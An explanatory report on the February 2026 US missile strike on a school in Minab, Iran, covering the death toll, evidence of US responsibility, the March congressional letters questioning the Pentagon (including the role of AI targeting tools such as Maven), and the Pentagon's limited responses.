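# US congressional demands for answers on the Minab school strike

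## What happened at the school in Minab?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in the southern province of Hormozgan. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In July, AP (2026) described the attack as the deadliest reported strike of the war. US officials have told reporters that the military's inquiry points to an American missile, but the Pentagon has not said so publicly. More than 160 members of Congress have asked the Pentagon what caused the strike and whether artificial intelligence helped choose the target.

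The missiles were part of Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign that began that day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days. He also reports that commanders used AI software to identify and rank targets.

### Two schools in one building

"Shajareh Tayyebeh" means "Good Tree". Shiva Amelirad, a teachers' union representative, told AP that more than 30 Iranian schools share the name. They serve families with close ties to state institutions, above all the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army. In Minab, some pupils were children of IRGC officers who worked next door, and others came from the local population, which is mostly Baluch and mostly Sunni.

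The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and its building had once belonged to the compound. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told a House committee in May that the school "is located on an active IRGC cruise missile base", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. AP concluded from satellite images and maps that the school was inside the same outer walls as the base, but that the building had been fenced off and converted into a school more than a decade earlier.

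The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, with separate playgrounds and entrances, according to Peace Mark, an Iranian human rights monthly. Each section had its own principal, and Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian casualties, lists both among the dead. Politicians and reporters tend to call it a girls' school, which has caused some confusion because Iran's list of the dead includes 73 boys and 47 girls. IranWire asked why so many boys were in a girls' school in a country that strictly separates the sexes, and the two-floor arrangement seems to explain this.

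It is less clear how many children were at the school that morning. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry said the school had 264 students, while Peace Mark put the number in the building at 403.

### The morning of 28 February

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, during Ramadan. Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40 a.m. When the news reached the school, teachers and administrators decided to send the children home and began ringing parents on landlines. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father who lived nearby came at once for his 10-year-old son, a resident of Minab told AP, and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on the way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. Many of the bereaved parents whose accounts Airwars collected said the strike came within half an hour of the first notice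 of closure.

Accounts differ on the exact time of the strike. The governor of Hormozgan said 10:45, one hour into the war, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was injured but survived, remembered the first impact at about 11:16, and the Iranian outlet Etemad Online gave 11:20. A mother who lost two children said the teacher's call came at 11, minutes before the news that the school was gone. The later time looks better supported because it comes from people who were at the school or on the phone to it, and it fits the first social media reports, which the New York Times dated to shortly after 11:30.

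The fullest account of the strike comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. Its report, published on 17 September, draws on interviews with 73 people, satellite imagery, video and munitions analysis. According to the findings quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the ground floor. Some children then went upstairs, and many of them died when the second missile hit that floor.

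Survivors' accounts mostly agree with this, but differ on the time between the first and second missiles. Zakeri was in the yard with her preschoolers when a rocket hit the school steps, and she estimated that the second missile hit less than a minute later. An 11-year-old in an upstairs class recalled that the windows shattered only a few seconds before a blast brought down her corridor. A Red Crescent doctor's account implies a longer gap. The doctor said staff led pupils to a prayer room and the principal phoned parents before the second bomb hit that part of the building, but may have confused calls made before the first missile with calls made after it. The education ministry's spokesman said three strikes hit the school, and in July AP still could not verify the number.

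The school was one of several buildings attacked. The UN investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base. Amnesty International counted 12 other structures hit in the compound and concluded that the school "was individually struck", which makes stray damage from a neighbouring blast an unlikely explanation. A separate reconstruction by Sky News and Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, found that the neighbourhood was bombed again while families and rescuers were still on the ground, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"*. That later attack was separate from the two missiles that hit the school in the morning.

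### Why the death toll is 156, 168 or 175

All three of these totals come from Iranian officials or state media, at different dates.

On the day of the strike, the official death toll rose from five to 108 by evening, with at least five other figures in between, according to Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026). It reached 165 by the end of the next day, when the search finished, and soon rose to 168. IranWire notes that when the Mehr news agency published this provisional figure of 168, citing education officials, those officials had fully identified only 99 of the dead.

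On 11 March, The Washington Post attributed the figure of "at least 175" to Iranian state media, in a story that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). There seems to be no breakdown of the figure by name or category. Twenty-five senators still used it in a letter of 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), three months after Iran had settled on a lower number.

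That lower number is 156, which Ebrahim Taheri, the prosecutor of Minab county, announced on 9 April as the final toll, replacing 168. Airwars reproduces the breakdown: 120 students, 26 teachers (all women), seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door, and a six-month-old fetus. On 28 April the state broadcaster IRIB gave its own list, which totaled 155, as reported in Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026). The two lists match in every category except the fetus, which IRIB left out.

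Taheri said only that the revision followed detailed investigations. The most likely reason for it is the condition of the bodies. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said rescuers could not at first identify about 40 percent of them, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. A count of partial remains made before the test results arrive can easily include the same person twice.

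Airwars then tried to confirm each name on the list from independent sources and reached a slightly higher total. Its record, last updated on 8 October 2026, has at least 157 named dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. This is the most recent figure backed by a list of names, though Airwars keeps 168 as the top of its range. The UN mission used "at least 156". The best-supported total is therefore 156 or 157, and 175 is best treated as an early figure that Iran itself has dropped.

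The number 168 has become a symbol. Iran's footballers wore "#168" pins when they arrived for the World Cup, and the Iranian team negotiating a pause in the war named itself "Minab 168". State media were still using the figure in late November, when Press TV's *Protest performance 'Remember Minab' held in Tehran* (2026) gave it as the toll.

### Whose missiles they were

Most foreign journalists could not enter Iran, and the government had shut down the internet, so early efforts to establish who was responsible relied on images. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs taken just after the strike or during the rescue. Experts who examined satellite images for AP said in a 6 March report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the tight pattern of damage was consistent with a targeted airstrike. Neither finding shows whether the strike was American or Israeli.

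The type of missile points to the United States. Mehr released a video, filmed from a construction site opposite the base, of a missile diving almost vertically into the compound. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, confirmed the camera's location. John Gilbert of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Time that the footage "conclusively shows a Tomahawk cruise missile". The Tomahawk is a long-range weapon launched from US Navy ships and submarines, and neither Israel nor Iran fields it. The video links Tomahawks to the raid on the compound but not necessarily to the strike on the school. However, YAC News reports that organisations specialising in weapons identification also confirmed that the munition in the school strike was a Tomahawk.

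Commentators have also cited geography to argue who struck the school, since American forces were understood to be striking the south of Iran and Israeli forces mostly the north and west. Without the missile evidence, this argument would be suggestive at best, and later statements from the US side have made it largely unnecessary.

Those statements began as leaks. Reuters was first to report that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, according to its own article in May (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). On 11 March the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the United States had hit the school with a Tomahawk, using outdated targeting data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Two officials familiar with the inquiry described the finding of US responsibility to The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). Sources told the Washington Post that the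 building had been on a US target list and that the military may have mistaken it for a military site.

The closest thing to an official statement came from Cooper, who told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 14 May that a US bomb may have destroyed the school, the New York Times reported in a story carried by the Miami Herald (2026). Five days later he told the House committee that his staff had spent a weekend checking 39 incidents of alleged civilian harm from a newspaper investigation. Only Minab "correlated with a U.S. strike", he said, according to Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. Cooper thus conceded that American forces were firing at that place at that time, but stopped short of accepting that they killed the children.

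The UN mission went further in September, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in the city of Lamerd. It also concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). This second finding is compatible with the leaks from the US inquiry, since a missile can hit its intended target even if the people who chose that target were wrong about what was there. The mission's report is not legally binding, and its standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The US government had not answered the mission's June requests for information and meetings.

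### The people who owe answers and the people asking

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth runs the Pentagon. Under him, Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, including Iran. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees oversee the Pentagon and write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets the Pentagon's policy and authorizes its spending. Mike Rogers, a Republican, chairs the House committee, and Adam Smith is its senior Democrat. The May hearing at which Smith questioned Cooper about the school was formally held to prepare the next NDAA, according to the committee's notice (House Armed Services Committee, 2026).

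The military's inquiry into the strike is called a "15-6", after Army Regulation 15-6, which sets out how the US Army conducts administrative investigations. A commander appoints an officer, who gathers documents and witness statements, writes findings, and usually recommends what to do about them. The report goes to the commander, not to the public, and the commander then approves the findings, changes them or sends them back. A 15-6 cannot convict anyone of a crime, but commanders can use its findings as grounds for disciplinary action.

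In this case the commander was Cooper, whose own headquarters was running the campaign. Stewart and Zengerle reported that the Pentagon has since elevated the inquiry without acknowledging any preliminary findings. Citing press reports, the senators wrote in their July letter that the investigation had been submitted in April and was still under review by senior Pentagon leaders. AP reported that by 17 September, more than six months after the strike, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the findings.

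## What did members of Congress ask in March 2026, and who signed?

In March 2026, members of Congress sent three joint letters about the Minab strike. On 11 March, 46 senators wrote to Hegseth, and 121 House members wrote to him the next day. On 27 March, 25 of the same senators asked Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, to open an investigation. No Republican signed any of the letters.

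| | Senate letter to Hegseth | House letter to Hegseth | Senate letter to Wicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 March | 12 March | 27 March |
| Signers | 46 | 121 | 25 |
| Reply requested by | 18 March | 20 March | No date |
| Contents | Six questions, most with several parts | Ten questions | Ten points for an inquiry to settle |

### Who wrote them, and when

Senators Brian Schatz, Jeanne Shaheen, Chris Van Hollen, Tim Kaine and Elizabeth Warren led the Senate letter to Hegseth. There appears to have been only one such letter, dated 11 March, although some later accounts date it to 17 March and describe a separate letter of 11 March led by Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin. The copy that the Office of Senator Peters (2026) published is dated 11 March and has Baldwin's name on it, and Zengerle (2026) reported on the letter for Reuters that day. Baldwin's office wrote in *Baldwin Presses Trump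 Admin for Answers on the School Bombing* that she "joined" a group of colleagues, and the passage it quoted opens in almost the same words as the letter.

According to the Office of Senator Booker's announcement, *Booker & Colleagues Press Defense Department for Answers on Deadly School Bombing*, Cory Booker and 41 colleagues asked Hegseth for a briefing by 10 April. But the signed letter has 46 names and does not request a briefing or mention that date. Booker's staff quoted the same opening paragraph as the signed letter, so they may have been working from an earlier draft.

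Representatives Jacobs, Ansari and Crow led the House letter and sent a copy to Admiral Cooper at CENTCOM (Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, 2026). Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, had helped establish the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that helps military commands prevent harm to civilians, according to *Crow, 120 Members Demand Answers on School Strike in Iran* (Office of Congressman Crow, 2026). Adam Smith and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also signed.

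Raphael Warnock of Georgia was the first signer of the letter to Wicker, which the Office of Senator Warnock (2026) published. Both earlier deadlines had passed by then. Warnock and his co-signers wanted the committee to run a bipartisan investigation, ending in a report and a public hearing, so that Congress would establish the facts for itself.

Each letter drew on newer press reports than the last. The senators who wrote on 11 March relied on reports from the previous week that US forces were "likely" responsible. A day later, the House members cited the New York Times report on the inquiry's preliminary findings. By 27 March, the senators were also citing the Washington Post report about the US target list, and reports that the outdated targeting data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

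### Responsibility and the choice of target

The senators first asked Hegseth whether US forces had carried out the strike. If not, they asked whether the United States had helped plan, coordinate or support it, which would cover an Israeli attack made with American help. If US forces were responsible, the senators asked what the intended target was, which weapons and systems were used, what level of command had authorized the strike, and "what led to the errant strike".

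"Errant" usually describes a weapon that misses its aim. The UN mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact, which would mean the error came earlier, in the choice of target. The senators' next question therefore looks more useful in hindsight, because they asked what analysis the military had done to determine the building's purpose and when it had completed it. The date matters because, as the senators pointed out, the building had been a walled-off school since at least 2016.

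Jacobs and colleagues also asked whether US forces were responsible, what the target was and why commanders had decided to strike it. They asked how much risk to civilians planners had expected and how many civilians the military now thought it had killed. They also requested a description of how the Pentagon selects and reviews targets across the whole campaign.

The senators who wrote to Wicker still asked whether US forces were responsible, but in most of their points they assumed that something had gone wrong with the intelligence. They asked how the military had used outdated information, who had approved the targets, and whether the strike was among those it had selected in advance for the first day of the war. Planners should have more time to check a target before a war than during the fighting, so advance selection would make the mistake harder to excuse.

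In both Senate letters, the senators incorrectly wrote that most of the dead were girls aged seven to 12, citing a newspaper report from 3 March. Iran's later list of the dead has more boys than girls.

### Legal review

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. It also prohibits attacks where the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule called proportionality. The senators asked Hegseth what analysis, if any, had led the military to conclude that the strike would be proportionate.

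The answer may reveal less than the question suggests. If planners mistook the school for a military building, they may have expected few or no civilian deaths, in which case the strike would nominally have met the proportionality rule. Its legality would then depend mainly on the other two duties, particularly on whether anyone had taken reasonable steps to find out what the building was.

Other questions responded to Hegseth's remark in early March that the campaign would have "no stupid rules of engagement" (the orders that tell forces when and how they may fire). The senators asked whether he was complying with the rules meant to prevent war crimes and what procedures implemented them. They noted that the United States had reported striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and that some targets were in populated areas, and asked what precautions the military had taken at that pace.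 Jacobs and colleagues asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack on the school as a possible war crime.

In both letters to Hegseth, the signers objected that he had removed senior military lawyers, whose job includes advising commanders on the law of armed conflict. But no one asked directly whether a military lawyer had reviewed this target before the strike. The closest questions were about authorization and approval, which an official could answer by naming a commander.

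### Civilian protection

The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR) programme has staff who work to prevent, investigate and learn from harm to civilians. Both groups that wrote to Hegseth believed budget and staff cuts had weakened the programme, including at CENTCOM. The senators asked what part CHMR staff at CENTCOM played in planning and targeting, and how the command had made up for the loss of dedicated teams.

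The senators also asked whether, before the war, the military had drawn up a no-strike list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack. They did not ask whether the school in Minab was on it, which seems a surprising omission, since a yes to their question would show only that a list existed.

The House members gave civilian protection far more space. Seven of their ten questions deal with it at least in part:

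- how the Pentagon was funding and applying the CHMR policies that Congress had required
- what precautions it was taking in planning and targeting
- whether it used "red-teaming", in which staff challenge a plan to find its weaknesses, and teams that study civilian life around a target, and how many people worked on preventing civilian harm
- how it would respond to reports of harm and learn from them
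- whether it would send more CHMR staff to the campaign, and what it needed from Congress to do so
- whether Iranians could report harm to the US military in Persian, Kurdish and other languages
- how it was working with Israel to bring the two countries' practices into line.

Jacobs and colleagues presented this as a military concern as well as a humanitarian one. They quoted General Joseph Votel, a former head of CENTCOM, who said causing heavy civilian casualties can undermine the mission and that the benefit of CHMR jobs outweighs the case for moving the money elsewhere.

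The senators who wrote to Wicker asked what systems the Pentagon had used to prevent civilian harm, and why these had "failed so completely on day one". The second question implies that working systems were in place. The earlier letters also leave open the possibility that the Pentagon had cut the staff who would have done the checking.

### The questions about artificial intelligence

All three letters contain questions about AI. By the time the House members wrote, the Pentagon had confirmed that it was using AI in the campaign. Cooper said in a video message on 11 March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). He did not say whether any of these tools had played a part in choosing the school.

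The senators asked Hegseth whether the military had used AI tools in planning or executing the strikes on the school. They also asked which operations in the wider campaign used AI or would use it, how, and for what purpose. They asked how people checked that AI-generated targets were accurate and legitimate, and whether there was any backup if that check failed. They requested a copy of the procedures that service members follow to verify such targets and recommend them for attack.

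Hegseth could have answered this last request without waiting for the military's inquiry into the strike, because the Pentagon either had written procedures for verifying AI-generated targets or did not. Parts of any such procedures might be classified, but Congress can receive classified documents.

The House questions are more specific. Jacobs and colleagues asked about the Maven Smart System by name. Maven is software from the company Palantir that combines surveillance data and helps military staff to identify and rank targets. The House members wanted to know:

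- whether AI helped to choose targets, evaluate intelligence or reach legal conclusions in the campaign, and if so how
- whether people reviewed what the AI produced, and at what point
- whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target
- if so, whether a person had verified that the target was accurate.

The lawmakers asked about Maven only in connection with the school, and did not mention Palantir. The National described their request more broadly, reporting that they were asking which Palantir tools the United States had used to plan its attacks on Iran.

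The Pentagon could truthfully answer that Maven did not "identify" the school even if the software contributed to the attack. The military develops strike targets from a targeting database, its authoritative record of sites. An analyst might have entered the building in that database years before the war, and Maven might only have moved it up a list or helped to prepare the strike. The senators' question about "planning or executing" the strikes is harder to avoid in this way.

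The question about human verification has a similar weakness because it begins with "if so". An official who said that AI had not identified the school would not have to say whether anyone had checked the target. The senators' question about the analysis of the building partly makes up for this, since it applies however the school became a target.

"Verify" could also mean anything from comparing the site with recent satellite images to merely approving an entry on a list. Jacobs and colleagues did not define the word, so they would learn little from a simple yes.

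The lawmakers' question about the timing of any human review is especially important because the answer would show whether a person had a realistic chance to notice the school. A general assurance that humans were involved would not show this. A person could check a site when it first enters the database, when planners assemble a list of targets, or shortly before launch. An early check can go out of date, for example if a military building later becomes a school. A late check can use newer information, but may amount to little more than approving a list if commanders are attacking 1,000 targets a day.

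Only the House members asked whether AI was making legal determinations. They cited no report that it was, so the question may have been a precaution. It is still reasonable, because judgments about proportionality depend on estimates of civilian harm, and software could supply those estimates even if a lawyer signs the final opinion.

The senators who wrote to Wicker asked more briefly how the military had selected the target, "including any role artificial intelligence played". This wording covers ranking targets as well as identifying them, and does not assume that AI had any role.

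### Publication of the findings

In both letters to Hegseth, the signers called for the release of the military's findings but set no date for it. The deadlines of 18 and 20 March applied to the numbered questions. The senators wanted publication "as soon as possible", along with any measures to hold people accountable. They copied their letter to the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog. Jacobs and colleagues also urged the Pentagon to publish the findings but did not mention discipline.

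The senators asked Wicker to have his committee find out how the Pentagon was investigating the strike, what any military investigation had found, and what action it recommended against those responsible. A committee report and a public hearing could make much of this public even if the Pentagon kept its own report secret. But Wicker would have to agree to open the investigation, and his party controlled the committee.

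### How the count passes 160

The count of more than 160 members of Congress demanding answers combines the signatures on the two letters to Hegseth, 46 from the Senate and 121 from the House, for a total of 167. No one is counted twice, because the signers sit in different chambers. The letter to Wicker doesn't change the total, because all 25 of its signers had already signed the letter of 11 March.

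Sources agree that 46 senators signed. *Warren, Van Hollen Lead 40+ Dem Senators to Press DoD* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) lists five senators by name and "41 colleagues". Two of the 46, Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Angus King of Maine, are independents who caucus with the Democrats, though some reporters called all the signers Democrats.

The House figure varies more. Crow's office announced the letter under the headline "Crow, 120 Members", meaning Crow and 120 others, or 121 in all. The National reported a total of 120, which seems to leave Crow out, while Common Dreams wrote "more than 120". According to a later statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, Crow, Jacobs and Ansari led 118 members, which also makes 121. The lawmakers themselves gave the figure as 121 in an October letter, published by the Office of Congressman Crow (2026), complaining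 that the Pentagon had answered none of their questions.

Eleanor Holmes Norton, one of the 121, represents the District of Columbia and cannot vote on bills on the House floor. Without her there are 166 signers, so "more than 160" is correct either way.

### Democrats who did not sign

John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only member of the Senate Democratic caucus who did not sign the letter of 11 March. He had supported the war from the start, praising Trump on the day of the first attacks for doing "what's right and necessary", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fetterman lone Senate Democrat not signing letter seeking answers* (2026). He was also the only member of the caucus to vote against a resolution to stop the air war, which Senate Republicans blocked a week before the letter.

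In a statement emailed to Reuters and carried by the Cyprus Mail (2026), Fetterman called the strike a tragedy and said that everyone agreed on "performing a full investigation". He added that the United States, unlike Iran, never intentionally targets civilians. His spokesperson said that he supported a comprehensive investigation whether or not he signed a letter.

He gave fuller reasons on CNN that evening, according to the transcript in Mediaite's *Kaitlan Collins Asks Fetterman Why He’s the Only Democratic Senator Who Didn’t*. He objected to colleagues who called the conflict a "war of choice", a phrase in the letter's first paragraph, and said he thought the operation was a good thing. He complained that "left media" had shown more anger about the school than about Iran's killing of protesters earlier in the year. He also argued that the letter had been "rendered moot" because the Pentagon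 had now agreed it was behind the strike.

The objection to "war of choice" is a real disagreement with the letter's wording. The claim that the letter was moot is much weaker, because the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility. That day's news came from officials describing a preliminary finding to reporters. Even a full admission would have left most of the senators' questions unanswered, including those about AI, the no-strike list and CHMR staff. Fetterman himself said the Pentagon should acknowledge an accidental strike if the United States was responsible, and that an apology would be appropriate.

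Dozens of House Democrats did not sign, including their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, but a missing signature is weak evidence of a member's views. Hillary Scholten of Michigan did not sign, but she wrote to Hegseth separately to ask how the military identifies its targets, according to the Office of Representative Scholten's *Rep. Scholten Demands Immediate Answers from Secretary Hegseth on U.S. Military Strikes* (2026). Gwen Moore of Wisconsin did not sign in March either, but she signed the October letter.

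Just over half of the senators who had written to Hegseth signed the letter to Wicker. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on Wicker's committee, signed the letter of 11 March but not this one. He does not seem to have explained why, though he may have preferred to raise the matter with the chairman directly. He joined Gillibrand, Van Hollen and colleagues (2026) when they wrote to the Pentagon again in July.

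### What Republicans said

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and almost all of them supported Trump's strategy on Iran. It is unclear whether Democrats asked any of them to sign. The wording would have made it hard for Republicans to sign, since the senators called the war unauthorized and accused Hegseth of disregard for the laws of war. Even in the letter to Wicker, which asked for a bipartisan inquiry, the senators wrote that the administration had failed to give a clear rationale for the war.

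Several Republican senators said they wanted to know what had happened. "We should learn everything we can about it," Todd Young of Indiana said in *Republicans pledge scrutiny of Iran school strike* (Everett, 2026). He expected lawmakers to ask "probing questions" so that the military could reduce such errors. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota wanted the administration to "get to the bottom of it" and, if it knew who was responsible, to admit fault. John Kennedy of Louisiana predicted that an investigation would find "a horrible mistake", and apologized for the strike on CNN the next day.

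Fewer Republican senators wanted Congress to investigate. In NOTUS's *Republicans Want Answers on Iran School Strike*, James Lankford of Oklahoma said that Democrats were asking "reasonable questions", but that a public hearing was the wrong way to pursue them while troops were in the field. He had similar questions himself, and wanted to know whether the school was the target or a missile had gone astray. Josh Hawley of Missouri supported the Pentagon's investigation and said he would wait for its results. Mike Rounds of South Dakota wanted a "complete report" and preferred a classified briefing to a public hearing because he expected to learn more from it.

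Lindsey Graham of South Carolina rejected public hearings on civilian casualties and an independent investigation of the strike. If it was a mistake, he said, "these things happen in war". John Hoeven of North Dakota was more open to hearings and expected more of them, but said senators had to be careful to support the troops and consider their safety.

Republicans made most of these remarks a day or so before the Senate letter, so the remarks were not replies to it. They suggest that the parties disagreed less about whether to investigate than about who should do it and how much the public should be told. Most Republicans who spoke were content to leave the inquiry to the Pentagon. Democrats wanted written answers within about a week and later asked for a separate congressional investigation.

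## How did the Pentagon respond?

The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. It sent a two-sentence reply to the House letter of 12 March, answering none of the ten questions and promising Congress the results of an investigation once it was complete. The investigating officer reportedly submitted findings in April. As of early December 2026, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon does not appear to have released them.

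### The first two weeks

Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for CENTCOM, made the first official comment on 1 March, the day after the strike. He said the command was "aware of reports concerning civilian harm" and was looking into them. On 4 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Pentagon was investigating whether the attack was American, and that the United States "would not deliberately target a school". Hegseth gave much the same answer that day, with few details.

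President Trump went further on 7 March and blamed Iran, calling its munitions "very inaccurate". Two people told the Guardian's Lowell that his claim came from an early US intelligence assessment that the missile was Iranian, which officials dismissed almost immediately (*Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*). Trump also suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have fired a Tomahawk of its own.

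On 11 March, the New York Times reported that the military's preliminary findings indicated the United States was responsible for the strike. When a CNN reporter asked Trump whether he accepted responsibility, he replied "I don't know about that", according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In a statement carried by NPR (2026), White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said the investigation was ongoing and that the United States, unlike Iran, "does not target civilians". The Pentagon did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

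Officials have continued to repeat Kelly's denial that American forces meant to kill civilians. A CENTCOM spokesperson used almost the same words in September, after reports that a US bomb had killed people at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak. The denial does not rule out a mistake, which is what most of the lawmakers suspected in Minab.

Hegseth went further on 13 March and promised a thorough inquiry led by an officer from outside CENTCOM. The Washington Post read this as a tacit acknowledgement of US responsibility. That seems fair, since the Pentagon had little reason to bring in an outside officer if it thought the missile was Iranian, but Hegseth did not say the US was responsible.

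House members later wrote that the Pentagon had "initially denied responsibility" for Minab. This describes Trump's remarks better than the Pentagon's, since Hegseth and Hawkins had said only that the military was looking into the reports. The Pentagon did deny responsibility for the attack on the sports hall in Lamerd, which took place on the same day as the Minab strike, 28 February. That makes the lack of a similar denial for Minab more significant.

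### The written reply to the House

Pentagon officials told the 121 House members that CENTCOM had opened an investigation and appointed an officer "from outside the USCENTCOM chain of command". They wrote that CENTCOM "will share the results of this investigation with Congress once it is completed". The text of the reply is public because some of the members quoted it in their letter of 8 October, published by the Office of Congressman Crow. They did not say when they had received it.

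The House members called this a refusal to provide any answers. The Pentagon could reasonably have postponed answering whether US forces hit the school, what they meant to hit and why commanders approved the strike, since those are matters for an investigating officer.

But most of the House questions did not depend on that officer's work. Officials could have used existing records to answer those about staff, funding and how Iranians could report harm. An inquiry into one incident was also unlikely to cover how the United States was working with Israel to protect civilians, or how it selected targets across the campaign.

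The reply does not mention artificial intelligence. Lawmakers had asked broader questions about how the campaign used AI and when people reviewed its output. These concerned existing practice, so the Pentagon did not need to wait for the findings on Minab to answer them.

The lawmakers' other AI questions were about the school itself, and the Pentagon had a better reason to wait before answering those. However, officials did not say whether they had asked the investigating officer to examine the role of AI, so the full findings could be published and still leave these questions unanswered.

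The promise to share the results had no date and covered Congress but not the public, although the House members had asked for publication. The investigating officer came from outside CENTCOM, but CENTCOM had opened the inquiry, appointed the officer and would decide when the work was complete. This arrangement protects the fact-finding from the officers who ran the campaign but leaves their headquarters in control of the result.

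In October the House members asked where the inquiry stood, when Congress and the public would see its findings, and what changes, if any, had been made to targeting practices since the strike. They did not repeat their questions about AI.

The senators who wrote on 11 March seem to have fared no better. No written reply to them appears to be public.

### What Hegseth and Cooper told Congress

Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee on 29 April that the strike was still under investigation, PBS reported. The next day he appeared before the Senate committee, where Kirsten Gillibrand of New York raised the school and said she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions. She also asked why he had cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians by 90 percent. Hegseth replied that no military works harder to protect civilian lives. Gillibrand asked about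 the cut again, but her time had run out.

Mike Rounds, a Republican, then asked whether the Pentagon still had the resources to avoid hitting civilians. Hegseth said it had every resource necessary, then brought up AI without being asked. "There is a human in the loop on decisions that are made," he said, according to the transcript published by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). He dismissed the suggestion that AI might act without a human as a "talking point" of the AI company Anthropic.

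This is probably the closest Hegseth has come to answering the lawmakers' questions about AI. But he did not say what the person in the loop checks or at what stage, and he did not connect the remark to Minab.

Cooper said more to the same committee on 14 May. He told Gillibrand that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation" from 13,629 munitions, according to the transcript in *Gillibrand Presses The Pentagon On Cost Of Iran War And U.S. Bombing* (2026), from her office. When she cited press reports of damage to 22 schools, he said there was no indication that they were true, then conceded that his command had not investigated them. He offered to have his staff look at each case and invited senators and their aides to CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa to see how the process worked.

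At the same hearing, Cooper partly answered one of the House questions. He said CENTCOM's team for civilian casualties had shrunk from 10 officers to one over the past year, according to The New York Times' *A Top U.S. Commander Dismisses Reports of Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026). He said most of the others had moved to new posts in the command and still helped to prevent civilian deaths, but he did not make clear how. His account is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's claim two weeks earlier that the Pentagon had every resource it needed.

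Cooper also pledged to release the results of the Minab inquiry. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, asked whether Cooper would reinstate some of the officers if the inquiry found a targeting error. Cooper called the question hypothetical and said, "We'll just see what the investigation says."

Five days later he told the House committee that the inquiry was "coming to the end" and that "transparency is important", but he was reluctant to give a date. He attributed the delay to the school's location on what he called an active cruise missile base, which made the case "more complex than the average strike" (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026, *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion*).

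### An investigation that kept nearing its end

In March, a US official expected the inquiry to take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The interviews seem to have gone faster than that, since a US official told CNN that the independent findings had reached CENTCOM in April (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, July). The investigator was a general officer whom the Pentagon has not named.

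If that date is right, Cooper's headquarters already had a version of the findings when he told Kelly to wait for the investigation's results. He may have meant the approved findings, but senators listening would probably have thought the investigator was still gathering facts.

The official, who spoke anonymously, told CNN that the delay after April occurred because the case needed further examination. The official said the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This is the most detailed explanation anyone in the government has given.

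Three other sources gave Cohen a less flattering account. They said the military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. The first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts review all relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) almost always does this work, but by early July no one had asked it to, which the sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

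They suspected a political motive. In 2025 a DIA assessment of this type contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The assessment reached the press, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One source said Pentagon leaders did not want a repeat and were "in damage control".

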